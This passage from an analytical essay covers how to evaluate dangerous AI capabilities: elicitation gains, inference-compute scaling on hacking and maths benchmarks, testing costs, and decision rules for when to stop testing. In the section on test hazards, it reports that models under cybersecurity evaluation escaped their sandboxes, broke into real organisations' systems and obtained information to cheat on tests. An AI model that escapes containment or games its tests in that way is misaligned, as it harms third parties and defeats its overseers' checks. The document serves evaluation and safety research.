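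How much a model gains also depends on how strong it already is, but the evidence is mixed on whether stronger models gain more or less. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often gained more, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was probably too weak to make much use of Naptime's tools. But *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes 72 runs in which AI models built scaffolds for weaker ones, and the gains were smaller when the weaker model was more capable, because it left fewer errors to correct. Both results could be true if a scaffold helps most when a model is strong enough to use it but not yet good at the task. In that case, the gains recorded for older models could be either too high or too low as an estimate for a new one.

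An evaluator cannot find the combined gain from several techniques simply by multiplying their separate gains. In one paper that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, researchers fine-tuned a model on scientific text, then had it answer each question many times and submit the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the second step raised the gain from 5 to 6 on one set of school mathematics problems and from 5 to 12 on a set of science questions. On a harder mathematics test, the gain rose from 1,700 to 1.2 million, a figure so large that they doubt the formula behind it.

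### A forecast and its authors' doubts

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate a trend from the same kind of evidence. Working with SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk, they wanted to know how dangerous an openly released or stolen model might become as people found better ways to use it.

They first adjusted each compute-equivalent gain to represent an "average task". For example, they put the gain from giving a model a web browser at 20 for answering questions, but reduced it to 8 because it helped less with other work. They then guessed how well the techniques within each category would combine. To combine the categories, they ranked the gains from largest to smallest and gave each one less weight than the one before:

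total gain = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × …

For instance, if one category had a gain of 100 and another a gain of 10, the total would be about 400 instead of 1,000. When applied to techniques in order of publication, the formula gave a total gain that grew about tenfold a year.

The 0.6 was a judgement, and the result is sensitive to it. Growth was about fourfold a year with 0.3 and about fortyfold with 0.8. They had little evidence for choosing a value. They had expected two of the agent techniques to overlap almost completely, but on one set of questions the two seemed to combine fully, with separate gains of about 4 and 400 and a joint gain of about 1,800.

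Lifland and colleagues ask readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously. They call many of their inputs quick guesses and say that the "average task" is poorly defined. They also expect diminishing returns from continued work on one model, since no technique is likely to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They mainly conclude that the existing data are insufficient and that researchers should run experiments on how techniques combine. They would also rather forecast scores on tests of dangerous abilities than compute-equivalents. That seems right for setting a prior, because danger thresholds usually describe what a model can do.

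### Expert judgement, scored forecasts and better records

Where the record contains too little data, an evaluator can ask experts, but should check how good their judgement is. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this in risk analysis. Experts first give ranges for quantities that the analyst knows and they do not. The analyst then gives more weight to experts whose ranges were narrow and contained the truth about as often as they claimed. An evaluator could ask experts to predict the results of unpublished retests of older AI models. This would show who is good at predicting ordinary gains, but perhaps not dangerous ones that have never occurred.

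Evaluators could also record forecasts at release and score them against later discoveries. A common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. When events are rare, it takes many forecasts to tell which forecaster is better. Suppose that testers later find a dangerous capability in two models out of 100. A forecaster who always said 0.02 would have a total score of 1.96, and one who always said 0.05 would have 2.05. Two more discoveries would reverse their order. It would probably be more useful to ask forecasters how far each model's test score will rise within a year, because every model retested then gives a result to compare with the forecast.

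Either approach needs better records than most published results provide. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test set-up unless it comes with a description of how the testers elicited the ability. Published scores may also change. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication.

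A usable record of each test would give the exact version of the model, the date, the tasks, the hours and computing used, and every method tried, including the failures. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on a benchmark for AI assistants, comes close. Its author fixed the sample of questions in advance and published the code, the settings and a log of every attempt. An evaluator of dangerous abilities would have to keep much of that secret, but could still publish the size and date of each gain.

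Someone also has to retest old models. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) finds that companies' safety frameworks mostly call for reassessment after further training, and treat gains from new scaffolds as an open problem. If evaluators instead retested every model after, say, six and twelve months, even when no one had reported a better method, the record would include the models that gained nothing.

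## What more effort buys and what it costs: evidence from 2026

A record of retests takes years to build, but evaluators can learn something similar from a single experiment by giving a model a much larger computing budget than usual and recording when each success occurs. In June 2026, researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a large study of this kind, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026). They tested 12 models on seven benchmarks, but ran only two of the models on all seven.

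The researchers measured effort in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Each model made five separate runs at every task, each limited to between 5 million and 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When a run grew too long for the model's memory, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could also submit new answers after its first. On five of the benchmarks, the researchers did one set of five runs in which they told the model whether each answer was correct, and another set in which they didn't.

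### Reading the cumulative curve

The cumulative curve shows the runs' average score by the time they have used a given number of tokens. If one of five runs succeeds after 1 million tokens, a second after 4 million and a third after 9 million, the curve rises to 20%, then 40%, then 60%. One set of long runs therefore shows what evaluators would have seen at every lower token limit.

The curve never falls because each run's score is based on its best answer so far, even if the model later replaces that answer with a worse one. This makes sense if the worry is an attacker who can check which answers work, but it overstates the model's capability if nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one.

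To see whether a curve was still rising when testing stopped, McFadyen and colleagues used the last doubling of the budget:

growth at the cap = (success at the cap − success at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

Dividing the gain from a doubling by log₁₀(2), or about 0.3, gives the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase. They treat growth below 1 point per tenfold increase as a plateau.

The table shows their average gains when the limit rises from the one published tests typically use to their own. The last column shows each gain per tenfold increase in the limit.

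| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
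| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Raw gains were small on both software benchmarks, but only SWE-Bench Pro looks nearly flat. The limit on TerminalBench rose by a factor of only 1.4, and its gain per tenfold increase in the limit is not far below that of FrontierMath. All six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving at the cap.

The uncertainty ranges for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are almost as large as the gains. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks, so each task accounts for about 8 points of the score.

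The two cybersecurity benchmarks are the most relevant to dangerous capabilities. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million.

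### What a flat curve can hide

On HealthBench, a token budget 625 times the typical one added almost nothing, partly because a stopping rule kept the models from using much of it. The software ended a run when a second model judged that three answers in a row meant the same thing. This stopped nearly every HealthBench run before the tokens ran out, so the result doesn't show that more effort is useless there.

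McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones that shared the same total token budget, and counted a success if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised success from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, with the median score as the pass mark, and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, the gain was under 3 points. These figures are the most a user could get from the extra runs, because someone still has to pick out the good answer from the ten.

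All the tests also used one simple scaffold, and McFadyen and colleagues present their results as a conservative lower bound. A plateau is therefore mainly evidence about the limits of one way of spending effort.

### Why older priors may be too low

Newer models often get more from a large budget. On the hacking exercises, the correlation between a model's release date and the steepness of its curve was 0.94, where 1 would mean that every newer model had a steeper curve than every older one. The correlation was 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

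AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect of larger token budgets by how long tasks take a skilled person. With 2.5 million tokens, the most capable models had an 80% success rate on cybersecurity tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster at the larger budget.

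The prior depends on how much models gain after testing. In the invented record of ten retested models, the average gain was one doubling of the odds of success, and a model that needed three doublings to reach the danger threshold had a prior of 0.023. If newer models gain 1.5 doublings on average, with the same spread, the prior rises to 0.067. In the example evaluation, that would raise the best number of campaigns from two to three. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of three doublings.

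The correction isn't always upward, though. McFadyen and colleagues compared long runs with sets of short ones on five benchmarks, and on all five, newer models gained less from being restarted several times. On FrontierMath, three of the later models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. A prior drawn from older models could therefore underestimate the gain from longer runs and overestimate the gain from repeated attempts.

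Older records are also hard to adjust because many scores were published without a stated budget. Of the 61 sources McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 gave no token limit.

### Estimating the next tenfold increase

An evaluator who cannot afford a larger test can forecast its result from how fast the success rate is still rising at the token cap. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model succeeds 40% of the time at 25 million tokens and 43% at 50 million. Gaining 3 points per doubling is equivalent to gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase, so the forecast for 500 million tokens is 53%. If the danger threshold is 50%, the model would reach it with about five times the tested budget.

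The lowest spending that reaches a fixed score may be a better result to report than a final score. METR (2026) describes this alternative, pointing out that a model's score at its plateau is not well defined if the curve never flattens. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. If cost rises in proportion to the limit, the model in the example would reach the threshold at about $50 per attempt. That would deter few attackers, so the evaluator might reasonably treat the model as dangerous without paying for the longer test.

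But the forecast depends on very few events. On 71 tasks with five runs each, a rise of 3 points means that only about 11 runs succeeded during the last doubling. Chance could easily have made that number 4 or 18, and across that range the model would need from about three to more than seventy times the tested budget to reach the threshold. The true range is probably wider, because five runs at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

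The curve may also flatten at large budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) describes tests of four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents kept improving, but each tenfold increase brought a smaller gain by the largest budgets. Extending a straight line from the middle of such a curve would overestimate performance at larger budgets.

The opposite error, underestimating what a model could do with a larger budget, is more dangerous. AISI finds that the tokens a task requires rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who counted only full completions at budgets up to 20 million would have seen none and forecast none at 200 million. Counting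 how many of the attack's 32 steps each model completed would have given some warning. AISI still lists estimating high-budget performance from low-budget runs as an open problem.

Measuring the whole curve precisely is also expensive. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, studied a simpler way of using more effort, in which a model generates several answers and a checker picks one. On a 100-question benchmark, a standard fixed design needs 192,000 answers to estimate the success rate at 64 budgets to within about 3 points, with 95% confidence in all 64 at once. In a new study, their own method certified a curve with 79,133 answers. That is manageable for short answers, but 79,133 agent runs at $10 each would cost nearly $800,000.

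### Replaying finished runs under a lower limit

Evaluators can also use a completed test to estimate what they would have missed under a tighter limit. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) did this in *Beyond Success Rate* with AI agents that attempted each of 39 hacking challenges three times. They retroactively marked an attempt as failed if its spending passed $0.80. The agents had not known their budgets, so a lower limit would probably not have changed how they worked.

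| Model | Success with a limit of $0.80 | Success in the full run | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) |

The last row is flat because the original run of DeepSeek v4 Pro had a limit of $0.75, which left a replay at $0.80 with nothing to remove. This isn't evidence of a plateau, since a replay can show what a lower limit would have missed but not what a higher one would find.

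The same researchers also tested the agents on a defensive task, investigating a recorded cyberattack. Extra spending improved scores less on this task. DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 73.0% with a limit of $2.10 per question and 73.9% in a separate run with a limit of $4.20.

For some models, the budget made no difference because they refused the tasks. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the hacking challenges and scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%, but it scored 87.2% in a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. Kassianik and colleagues acknowledge that other things may also have changed between the two runs. An evaluator who counted the refusals as null results would have almost no chance of detecting a dangerous capability, however much they spent.

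### Computing, expert time and delay

Most published costs cover computing alone, and they are modest by the standards of an AI company. If AISI's average of $10 per run holds for all 71 hacking exercises, five runs at each would cost about $3,600 per model. Other published figures are of a similar size or somewhat larger:

- *EarlyEval* (2026) cites costs of several hundred dollars to more than $2,200 for testing one model once on a software benchmark.
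- *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs. Testing one leading model once on the GAIA benchmark can cost $2,829.
- Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, allowed each model $300 for each of 68 unsolved mathematical problems, or up to $20,400 per model. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them.
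- *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a study of how to make tests look more like real use, puts its own bill at about $200,000.

These totals can grow quickly. On its cybersecurity tasks, AISI finds that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same number of points, so each further gain of that size costs about twice as much as the last. The choice of software also affects the cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* mentions a comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied by a factor of 33 between agent set-ups.

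To avoid paying for useless tokens, AISI recommends looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the token limit is too low for many attempts to succeed. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again as more money goes to runs that are already stuck. AISI suggests testing near the limit where the cost per success is lowest. That seems sensible for estimating what an ordinary attacker would pay, but it could mislead an evaluator who wants to rule out a capability, because a rich attacker who needs only one success can keep spending past that point.

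Expert time probably costs more than computing when people run a campaign by hand. The investigators in the auditing game on sandbagging used 240 person-hours in all. At an illustrative $150 an hour, that is $36,000, or ten times the estimated computing cost of AISI's hacking exercises.

Delay can cost more than either. A model generates each long run one step at a time, so spending more cannot shorten a run much, although many runs can proceed in parallel. Epoch AI (2026) allows 72 hours of working time for each attempt at its unsolved problems. People who adapt their methods to earlier results need longer. While they work, the company withholds the model, which is in effect the fallback. If a needless fallback means ten lost weeks and costs 10, as in the example evaluation, a campaign that delays release by one week costs 1 even if the computing is free.

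An evaluator who can test without delaying release should therefore test more. If the cost per campaign fell from 1 to 0.1, the best number of campaigns in the example would rise from two to four. Cutting the cost tenfold raises the best number about as much as a tenfold increase in the loss from a missed capability.

### When the test itself does harm

In 2026, models under test reached real systems outside the laboratory. CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes the best-known case in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had left their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. According to one timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI had found related behaviour weeks earlier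 during training, fixed the immediate flaws and carried on.

Anthropic made similar disclosures. The Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. In September, Reuters reported a fourth incident in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

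Besides harming the organisations, the incidents interrupted AI training and testing. OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) announced that the company had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that after another incident in September, this time during training, OpenAI paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. An accident in one test can therefore stop other tests, and evaluators lose the information those tests would have produced.

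### Adding the hazard to the stopping rule

The expected harm from a campaign is the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause, including any pause that follows. The rule for a further campaign becomes

run it only if EVSI > direct cost + expected harm from the test

The evaluator should apply this to whole plans when one campaign alone could not change the decision. In the example evaluation, the first campaign is worth 5.8 and costs 1. If each campaign also carried an expected harm of 1, two campaigns would still be the best plan. If the expected harm were 4, the evaluator should run only one campaign. If it were 5, the evaluator should run none and use the fallback.

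However, a model probably needs a dangerous capability to break out of a test, so assuming a fixed hazard is too simple. Suppose that a harmless model never causes an accident, that a dangerous one has a 0.1 chance of causing one in each campaign, and that an accident, like a missed capability, causes a loss of 1,000. The expected harm from the first campaign is 0.02 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 2. The second campaign takes place only if the first finds nothing. By then a hidden capability is much less likely, so the second campaign adds only 0.4.

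Two campaigns remain the best plan, but the total expected loss rises from 2.8 to 5.2. If the chance of an accident with a dangerous model exceeds about 0.29, the fallback is better than starting to test. In this version, the hazard mainly affects whether the evaluator should start testing. It has little effect on when to stop, because the benefit and danger of another campaign shrink together as null results accumulate. Testing is most dangerous for an evaluator with a high prior that the model is dangerous.

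Evaluators can reduce the hazard by isolating the model more strictly, but this makes the test less realistic, so it may find less. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot fully reproduce settings such as classified networks and advanced laboratories, and that after recent containment failures they should not try. Suppose stricter isolation cuts the chance of an accident from 0.1 to 0.01 but lowers the detection probability from 0.8 to 0.6. The best plan is then three campaigns instead of two, with a total expected loss of 4.6 instead of 5.2. With these invented figures, the safer test is worth using unless isolation lowers the detection probability below about 0.54.

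## When the possible loss has no known limit

The example evaluation assigns a number to every loss. A developer can estimate what a delayed release would cost, but nobody knows how bad the worst misuse of a future model could be. Economists have argued about the same difficulty in climate policy. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved what he called the dismal theorem. Under his assumptions, the expected loss from a catastrophe with no known limit is infinite, however much data people have collected. He included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of comparable dangers, though he thought climate change more pressing.

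### How learning leaves a fat tail

Weitzman measures welfare through consumption, the goods and services people use, after subtracting climate damage. He sets today's consumption to 1 and defines Y as the natural logarithm of future consumption. Y is 0 if consumption stays the same, and −10 if it falls to about 1/22,000 of today's level.

Suppose Y follows a normal distribution with a known average and standard deviation. Extreme falls in Y are then extraordinarily unlikely, because the probability shrinks faster than exponentially with distance from the average. Statisticians call this a thin tail.

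Now suppose that nobody knows the standard deviation, so people must infer it from n past observations. Bayes' rule makes very large values improbable but never rules them out. The forecast for Y is therefore an average of many normal curves, some of them very wide. Near the middle, this average looks almost like a single normal curve. Far from the middle, nearly all the probability comes from the few very wide curves. The result is a Student's t distribution, and far out its height is proportional to

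1 / |y|ⁿ⁺ᵏ

where k stands for the strength of prior knowledge. This is a fat tail, which shrinks more slowly than an exponential. More data makes n larger and the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data makes the tail shrink exponentially.

Weitzman uses a standard utility function to convert consumption into welfare. An extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. In terms of Y this is exp(−ηY), which grows exponentially as consumption collapses. If η = 2 and n + k = 10, moving from Y = −10 to Y = −20 makes the outcome about 1,000 times less likely but makes each unit of consumption about 485 million times more valuable. As Y falls further, the value keeps growing faster than the probability shrinks, so the total of probability times value has no limit.

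Strictly, the theorem is about the expected value of one extra, guaranteed unit of future consumption. If η is above 1, the expected loss of welfare is also infinite.

### Putting a bound on the loss

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) objects that this utility function has absurd consequences. It would require society to spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid however small the chance of an impact, even if it were one in 10^1,000,000. He would treat the end of consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, much as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death.

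Weitzman had already added a bound of this kind. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying, and he puts it at very roughly 100 times a person's consumption. He then imagines a similar figure for civilisation, which gives consumption a floor and makes the expected loss finite. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) argues that critics can easily remove the infinite expected loss, but the result still depends on obscure details of how they removed it. If the figure for civilisation is 1,000 times consumption, he calculates that society should give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. His formula gives 33% if the figure is 100, and 98% if it is 10,000.

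Nordhaus also doubts that real tails are fat enough for the theorem to hold. In a simplified version of the model, severe falls in consumption follow a power law, and the theorem holds only if risk aversion is at least one more than the exponent. He estimates exponents between about 2.3 and 4.5, using falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and a second set of historical disasters. An exponent of 3 would require risk aversion of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. This is somewhat reassuring about national economic collapses, but it is weaker evidence about a global catastrophe, because none of those countries experienced one.

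Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, finds the objections to the utility function more convincing than those to the fat tail. He shows that a more general family of utility functions keeps expected welfare finite and can make policy depend fairly little on the tail. But even if every individual's utility has a lower limit, society's combined welfare may not, because the total can depend heavily on a tiny minority who are extremely averse to risk. Choosing a lower limit is therefore partly an ethical decision about how society should value a catastrophe.

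### Where higher stakes end testing

As Nordhaus points out, the original theorem includes no policies, so it does not directly determine what anyone should do. Millner reports a similar criticism by Horowitz and Lange, and by Karp, that an infinite value for the first unit saved does not mean society should save everything. If each sacrifice brings a guaranteed benefit, the best amount to save is finite. Millner replies that climate policy offers no such guarantee, and that the answer depends on how far a policy thins the tail. The expected loss might be finite under every policy, finite only once society spends enough, or infinite however much it spends.

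An evaluator with a completely safe fallback can always keep the expected loss finite. In the example evaluation, the fallback has an expected loss of 9.8. If the loss from a missed capability is infinite, release has an infinite expected loss after any number of null results, because even a tiny probability multiplied by infinity is infinite. The evaluator must therefore use the fallback. Perfect information would still be worth 9.8, since it would let the evaluator release the harmless models, but a campaign with any chance of a miss is worth nothing.

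The loss does not have to be infinite for this to happen. At 100 million, the fallback was already slightly better than nine campaigns, the longest plan worth considering. Those nine cost about 8.85 on average, which leaves about 0.95 before the total exceeds the fallback's 9.8. The expected loss from releasing the model after nine null results is

0.02 × 0.2⁹ × M

where M is the loss from a missed capability. This stays below 0.95 only if M is less than about 93 million, so above that figure no amount of testing is worthwhile.

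That cut-off is very sensitive to the other illustrative figures:

| Change to the example | Loss above which testing is not worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 93 million |
| Needless fallback costs 20 instead of 10 | 900 trillion |
| Each campaign costs 2 instead of 1 | 60,000 |
| Detection probability is 0.3 instead of 0.8 | 1,700 |
| A 1 in 1,000 chance that every campaign shares a fatal flaw | 185,000 |

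The last row uses an argument that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A very small calculated probability is only as reliable as the calculation, so the chance of a mistake in the reasoning has to be included:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the reasoning is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

After nine null results, the simple calculation puts the probability of a hidden capability at about 1 in 100 million. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the campaigns are not independent because a shared flaw stops all of them from finding the capability. The probability then cannot fall below about 1 in 50,000, roughly 2,000 times the calculated figure. Few evaluators could claim to be more than 99.9% sure of their methods, so the lower cut-off is probably more realistic.

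Nordhaus suggests a practical way to check whether extreme events dominate a decision. A city planning for earthquakes could work out how far to build from a fault if it considered only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, then repeat the calculation with rarer and stronger ones included. The city can stop once the best distance settles, but if the distance keeps growing, extreme events dominate the decision. In the original example, the expected loss from release grows without limit as M rises, but the best action is always the fallback once M exceeds 93 million. An evaluator with a safe fallback therefore needs to know only that the worst case is above that cut-off, not how bad it is.

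### When no fallback is safe

The conclusion changes if the model's weights are already public, because withholding the model no longer achieves anything. Suppose also that defenders can prevent the harm only if a campaign shows them what to defend against. The first campaign is then worth 0.8 × 0.02 × M, which is 16 if M is 1,000 and 1.6 million if M is 100 million. With no safe fallback, this value keeps growing as M grows. The best number of campaigns is still two when M is 1,000, but it rises to nine at 100 million and 15 at a trillion, where an evaluator with a safe fallback would not test at all. If M were infinite, every campaign would be worth an infinite amount and the evaluator would never have a reason to stop.

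All of that value depends on defenders being able to use the discovery. If they could do nothing, the harm would be the same with or without testing, so a campaign would be worth nothing however large M was. Nordhaus makes this point about asteroids, arguing that the very worst impacts are irrelevant to the choice of policy if no policy can prevent them.

Suppose another developer might release an equally dangerous model, so that withholding the first one only halves the chance of harm. The fallback is still the right choice when M is large, and knowing whether the model has the dangerous capability still saves at most 9.8 on that decision. But if evidence of the capability persuaded the other developer to hold back too, it would prevent the remaining half of the harm. Perfect information would then be worth a further 0.01 × M, which grows without limit as M does.

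Nordhaus hoped that people could correct climate policy as they learned more. Weitzman replied that a warning could come too late, because about 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the atmosphere is still there a century later. Published model weights are even harder to remove, so a developer who releases them can't count on watching what happens and withdrawing the model if necessary.

Caution may also carry a catastrophic risk. Weitzman asks how economists should compare the fat tail of climate change with the fat tails of proposed solutions, such as nuclear power and geoengineering. If release and the fallback both have an infinite expected loss, comparing those losses cannot show which is better.

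Large but finite losses are easier to compare. Suppose the fallback withholds the model for ten weeks, and a harmless model would have had a 0.005 chance of preventing a separate catastrophe, also of size M, during those weeks. The expected loss from a needless fallback is 10 + 0.005M, and a one-week campaign loses a tenth of that. The best plan is two campaigns when M is 1,000 and three for any M above about 6,500, even a trillion. The size of the catastrophe almost cancels out because it increases the loss both from missing a dangerous model and from withholding a harmless one. The decision depends instead on the two probabilities, 0.02 and 0.005, and an evaluator may have little evidence for either.

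### Overconfidence and the value of a test

Weitzman's fat tail comes from admitting uncertainty about how wide a distribution is, but people usually admit too little. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, review experiments in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value. Typically, 20% to 45% of the true values fell outside those ranges. Experts are overconfident too. New measurements of physical constants have landed far outside the old margins of error 10% to 40% of the time, when 2% would be normal.

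Overconfidence can also make a test look less valuable than it is, because a prior that gives too little probability to surprising results usually gives too little to the results that would change the decision. Hammitt and Shlyakhter showed how large this error can be, using 382 forecasts of American energy demand in 1990. They measured the loss from a wrong forecast by the square of its error, so the value of perfect information was the average squared error. That was 668 times the value implied by the forecasters' stated ranges under a normal distribution. Without the 67 worst forecasts, it was still about 15 times the implied value.

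The forecasters had no safe alternative to limit their losses, so the factor of 668 does not apply to an evaluator who has one. Hammitt and Shlyakhter study a closer case, the choice between allowing a solvent used to decaffeinate coffee and requiring a substitute. Perfect information about the solvent's cancer risk was worth most when the two options had similar expected risks. Its value fell about 14-fold when they made the substitute ten times safer, and about 250-fold when they made it a hundred times safer, because the substitute was then so clearly better that research was unlikely to change the choice.

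They also show that overconfidence can make information look too valuable when a less confident prior would clearly favour the cautious option. Both errors are possible in the example evaluation. An evaluator who sets the prior at 0.001 when the evidence supports 0.02 will release the model without testing it. An evaluator who is too sure that the loss cannot exceed 1,000 will value the first campaign at 5.8, although no campaign would be worthwhile if the loss could be a billion.

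### Rules that avoid naming the loss

A regulator could avoid estimating M by setting a cap on the probability of disaster. If the cap were one in a million, an evaluator in the example would need seven null results before release. But the choice of cap still implies an estimate of the loss. If a needless fallback costs 10, a cap of one in a million is right only if the loss from a missed capability is about 10 million. Like Kaur's rule, the cap also ignores the cost of testing. And if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all the campaigns share a fatal flaw, no number of null results would be enough to meet the cap.

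Another possible rule is to treat very small probabilities as zero, which would stop remote possibilities from determining every decision. Analysts often do this without saying so. Weitzman objects that a small and imprecise probability is not zero, and that any cut-off is arbitrary. He argues that vaguer estimates of an extreme event make it harder for a risk-averse decision-maker to ignore. The rule also fails when small risks add up. If evaluators ignored every chance below one in a million, developers could release 10,000 models, each with a 1 in 2 million chance of causing a disaster, and nobody would count the combined risk of about 1 in 200.

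In *Value of GCR Information*, Barrett (2017) avoids converting lives into money. He values research by how much it would improve the cost-effectiveness of measures to reduce global catastrophic risks (GCRs), using asteroid and comet impacts and nuclear war as examples.

In an invented example, a fixed budget can pay for one of two safeguards. The first would lower the probability of a catastrophe by 0.001. The second is equally likely to lower it by 0.004 or do nothing, so it is the better choice, with an average reduction of 0.002. If research could reveal in advance whether the second safeguard works, the average reduction would rise to 0.0025. That research would be worth up to a fifth of the budget, provided that each safeguard's benefit is proportional to spending.

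This answer is the same whether the catastrophe would cost a million or a trillion. But the method assumes a fixed budget. It can help a safety team divide its money between testing and safeguards, but a developer deciding whether to delay a release still has to weigh a smaller chance of catastrophe against lost sales and lost benefits to users.

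## Stopping when no prior can be justified

An evaluator may be as unsure of the prior as of the worst possible loss. In the invented record of ten retested models, the prior was 0.023, but other reasonable assumptions gave values from 0.006 to 0.17. When nobody can justify a single probability, decision theorists call the uncertainty "ambiguity".

In the example evaluation, a prior of 0.001 justifies no campaigns, 0.02 justifies two and 0.05 justifies three. An evaluator who can say only that the prior is between 0.001 and 0.05 therefore doesn't know whether to test at all.

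### Wald's problem with a set of priors

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald studied how long to keep collecting evidence when every observation costs something. After each observation, the decision-maker either takes one of two final actions or makes another observation. A Bayesian, who starts with one prior and updates it by Bayes' rule, needs only two probability thresholds to decide. With the example's illustrative figures, a Bayesian evaluator should release the model if the current probability of a hidden capability is below about 0.001, use the fallback if it is above about 0.76, and keep testing if it is in between.

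Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022), in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, study the same problem for someone with a set of priors. Their basic model fits the example evaluation well because searching can produce conclusive evidence for one of two states and never gives a false alarm, just as a campaign can prove that a capability is present.

Their decision-maker follows maxmin expected utility, a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for in 1989. She calculates each option's expected result under every prior in the set and chooses the option whose lowest expected result is highest. When the results are losses, she chooses the option whose highest expected loss is lowest.

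She also updates prior by prior, applying Bayes' rule to each one separately. After one null result, the range from 0.001 to 0.05 becomes about 0.0002 to 0.0104. She keeps every prior, however poorly it predicted the evidence. Auster and colleagues mention an alternative, which is to keep only the priors that best explain the evidence. In the example, that would leave only the lowest prior after one null result, and the evaluator would release the model immediately.

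### Why she tests longer, and why she may stop early

The decision-maker worries that she will pay for every campaign when the model lacks the capability, or that she will miss the capability and release a dangerous model.

With priors from 0.001 to 0.05, the second worry always outweighs the first, so the highest prior is the worst case. She therefore runs three campaigns, as a Bayesian who started at 0.05 would, which is one more than a Bayesian who started at 0.02 would run.

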